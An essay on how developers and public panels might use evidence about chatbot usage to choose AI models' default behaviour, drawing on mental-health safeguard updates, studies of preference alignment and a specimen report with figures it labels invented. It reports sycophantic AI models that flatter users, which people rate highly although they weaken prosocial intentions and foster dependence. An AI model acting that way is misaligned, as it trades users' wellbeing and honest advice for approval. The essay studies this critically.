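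With OpenAI's October 2025 update for people in distress, the share of ChatGPT replies that followed the company's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent on test prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 percent on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These results include a starting point, which OpenAI's figures for real use lack. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the company picked the test cases because models were likely to fail them, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

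OpenAI also changed several things at once. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that the update sent sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. If users' distress had fallen afterwards, nobody could have told from the totals which change had helped.

A better report would give weekly figures for several months before and after the change, using the same categories and classifier throughout. It would show how the mix of subjects and users had shifted, and list every other change to the model with its date. The developer could also introduce the new default in a few countries first. If objections fell there and not elsewhere, a worldwide trend would be unlikely to explain the drop. This would still be weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because something else could have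 reduced objections in those countries in the same month.

### What people choose and what they would endorse

Even a perfect experiment showing that users prefer one default would not prove that the default is right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People who talked to a sycophantic model came away with weaker intentions to act considerately towards others, yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that chose between these models by ratings or return visits would have chosen the sycophantic one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

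Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this can happen even when a company only wants to make its users happy. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that the guests have finished the crisps and refills the bowl, although some guests hoped he would take it away.

In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, such as a post or a video, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, and a probability p that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Each item is worth v to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the person uses the service at all, then on average:

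length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that the items are messages in a chat, that v is 2 and W is 1, and that a developer tries two changes.

| | q | p | Messages | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More useful version | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting version | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five messages to eight. The first makes people better off and the second makes them worse off, but an A/B test that measured only session length couldn't distinguish them. If the developer made the second version even more tempting, sessions would keep getting longer until the benefit fell below zero. The reflective self would then stop opening the app, and use would suddenly drop to zero.

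Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving outsiders the same records wouldn't help, because a well-meaning third party would also see only what people did. They suggest asking users. People with the tempting version would say that they had wanted to send about five messages and sent eight. The model fits a feed of videos better than a chat, since people have to write something to continue a chat. It also assumes that people really want what their reflective selves want. That seems reasonable, but it is a value judgement that no one can derive from the records.

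### Three problems with following preferences

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that we can't work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. He describes three problems with aligning AI to the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, and each could arise in a conversation about a partner.

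People sometimes want things that harm them, because of addiction, poor information or a wish to hurt themselves. A user might go back every night to a model that keeps her angry. People also have preferences about how others behave, and some of these preferences are malicious. Someone could ask how to find out what another person has been writing, and rate a helpful answer highly. Finally, people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Somebody who has lived with a controlling partner for ten years may ask only how to avoid upsetting him, and may be grateful for the advice.

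Gabriel objects to following what people would want if they were well informed and reasoned clearly, because a fully informed person could still want to harm themselves or others. He also argues that serving a person's real interests is not enough, since stealing may be in someone's interest without their being entitled to steal. Marcus has an interest in how the assistant describes him to Dana, but he never gets to rate the reply. Any children the couple have would also have an interest in how he is described.

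In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an assistant should instead meet norms that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good assistant admits when a choice is hard, helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. That supports giving Dana a list. But they also worry about preferences that people form in oppressive circumstances, and that concern could support telling her plainly that Marcus shouldn't be reading her messages. Neither their standard nor a count of how many users liked each reply would settle which one is right.

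Developers also make value judgements when they decide what to count. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the classifier it used to find sycophancy in personal guidance. The classifier checked whether the assistant was willing to push back, hold its position when challenged and speak frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality, an even higher share than for relationships. This will alarm somebody who thinks an assistant should correct weak reasoning about anything, but somebody who thinks it should respect a grieving widow's belief that her husband is watching over her may count many of the same replies as tact. Anthropic itself says that many questions remain open about what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it.

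### What the facts can still rule out

A defender of usage evidence can accept most of this and reply that any reasonable choice still depends on consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still treat the preferences that researchers collect as information about what we care about. Someone who favours the list because it respects Dana's autonomy is also making a factual claim, that people given a list do more of their own thinking. If a trial found that most of them just asked a friend to decide, the autonomy argument would be much weaker.

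Facts can also lead people with different values to agree. Suppose the assistant could ask everyone who is thinking of leaving a partner whether they feel safe at home. Of 1,000 such people, 30 are in danger and 970 are not. One member of a citizens' panel would accept up to 50 unneeded questions to get help to one person in danger, and another would accept up to 500. If asking got help to all 30, the assistant would ask about 32 unneeded questions for each person helped, and both members would vote for it.

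Now suppose a trial shows that the question leads only one in ten of the people in danger to seek help they wouldn't otherwise have sought. The question then helps three people, with about 323 unneeded questions asked for each person helped, and the two members disagree. Ordinary usage data could show the share of people in danger, but only an experiment or a good substitute for one could show the question's effect.

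This reply is strong where people broadly agree about what counts as harm. Gabriel thinks most people accept some core elements of wellbeing, such as physical health and security. The reply is weaker against someone who rejects this kind of calculation. A panel member might think that an assistant has a duty to check on anyone who could be in danger, however rarely it helps, or that it has no business asking. Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals that can't easily be added up and traded against a total. The reply also helps little in choosing a default on spirituality, where people disagree about what would count as a good result.

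So usage evidence probably settles more than the sceptic suggests about defaults that affect people's safety, and much less about defaults on faith or politics. The people choosing either kind of default would need to see the evidence.

### What Anthropic's public panel judged

Two developers have asked members of the public to help choose their models' values. One of them, Anthropic, ran an exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and published the results in October 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults wrote and voted on rules for a chatbot using Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

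To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the probabilities that a member of each group agreed with it. Statements needed a score of about 0.72, which takes 85 percent agreement in each group if both agree at the same rate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly fair in saying that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because a bare majority wasn't enough and either group could block a statement. But women with violent partners are too few to form a group in such a sample, so the method gives them no special protection.

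Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules, and kept everything else the same, down to the random seeds, so the comparison is good evidence of how the rules affected the model. The public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well at maths and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The comparison gives little evidence about effects on users because it relied on tests and paid raters.

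Participants judged general statements such as "AI should be respectful" without seeing examples of a model's replies or any usage evidence. Under one rule that passed, the model should choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Some people who voted for it might want Dana to get a balanced list, and others might think an objective reply would say Marcus is behaving badly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that examples of model behaviour would have helped. They also let the model decide what to do when two rules conflict.

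### What OpenAI's participants judged

In a more concrete exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review 5 to 20 prompts each, on subjects where the best reply is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, participants ranked four replies, one from GPT-4o and three written to reflect different views, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 percent of the time. Most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

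These participants, unlike Anthropic's, could see what each default would look like in a conversation. But the prompts were synthetic, and OpenAI's account includes no figures on how often such requests arise, who makes them or what happens afterwards. A person who ranks four replies to a question about a partner will probably picture one couple. She may prefer a direct answer for that couple without knowing whether one in 30 or one in 3,000 of the people who ask are afraid of their partner.

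After the participants had ranked the replies, OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed their preferences against risks that the data couldn't show, such as that a looser rule might allow mass manipulation or that the model might not reliably tell what a user intended. They adopted some proposed changes, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI says that participants judged each case without weighing such trade-offs, and that it didn't check the final proposals with them. The reviewers may well have been right, but participants who knew what the reviewers knew might have ranked the replies differently, and OpenAI could have found out by asking them.

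OpenAI already had some of what it needed. Six months earlier, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI also planned to add cases found in real-world use to its own tests of whether models follow the Spec. Privacy is a good reason not to show the public real conversations, but it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI from sharing a page of statistics with them.

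### A specimen report

The following example, which uses invented figures, shows what that page should contain. Suppose a citizens' panel has to decide how an assistant should respond by default when an adult asks whether to leave a partner. The current default is to give a list of considerations, and the alternative is to ask whether the person feels safe before giving the same list.

| What the panel needs to know | Specimen figure | Source |
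|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Adults on consumer plans; no business customers, under-18s or people who opted out | Developer's records |
| How often does the question arise? | 400,000 people last quarter; 0.2% of conversations | Classifier |
| How many may be in danger? | About 3% mention violence, threats or control; the true share is probably 2–4% | Classifier, corrected for errors that human readers found |
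| What does the model do now? | Gives only a list, 74%; advises leaving, 10%; advises staying, 4%; only refers the person elsewhere, 12% | Classifier |
| What does it do when people mention danger? | Gives only a list, 52%; advises leaving, 31%; advises staying, 2%; only refers the person elsewhere, 15% | Classifier |
| How do people react? | 15% object to the reply; 9% repeat the question | Classifier |
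| How does it treat the partner? | In 6% of replies, states a motive as fact from one side's account | Classifier, checked by people with different views |
| What changed after the last update? | Weekly figures for six months on each side, with dates of all other changes | Developer's records |
| Do people in danger seek help within three months? | 20% with the list alone; 30% with the safety question | Randomised trial of 20,000 consenting adults |
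| Would people want the same kind of reply again, three months later? | 61% with the list alone; 64% with the safety question | Follow-up survey in the same trial |

The trial is too small for its result to be decisive. Each half had 10,000 people, but only 3 percent of them were in danger, so the trial compares about 300 people on each side. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 percentage points, which means between about 190 and 1,100 unneeded questions for each extra person who seeks help. The panel member who would accept 500 couldn't tell how to vote. A larger trial would narrow the range.

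Marcus reads Dana's messages, so a follow-up survey that mentions her question could put her in danger. The researchers would have to agree on a safe way to reach her before the trial began. If they lost touch with the people most at risk, the results would make both defaults look safer than they are. The last row also has the problem of adaptation, since someone who stayed with a controlling partner may say she is content with the advice.

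Along with the figures, the panel should get two or three invented conversations for each category, so that members know what a category like "advises leaving" looks like in practice. The panel should also get the wording of the questions used to classify the real conversations, and the best arguments for each default from people who favor it.

The organisers could ask members to vote after reading the conversations and again after seeing the figures. If many members changed their votes, the figures were worth collecting. If hardly any did, either the figures measured the wrong things or the members disagree about values, which a larger sample wouldn't resolve.
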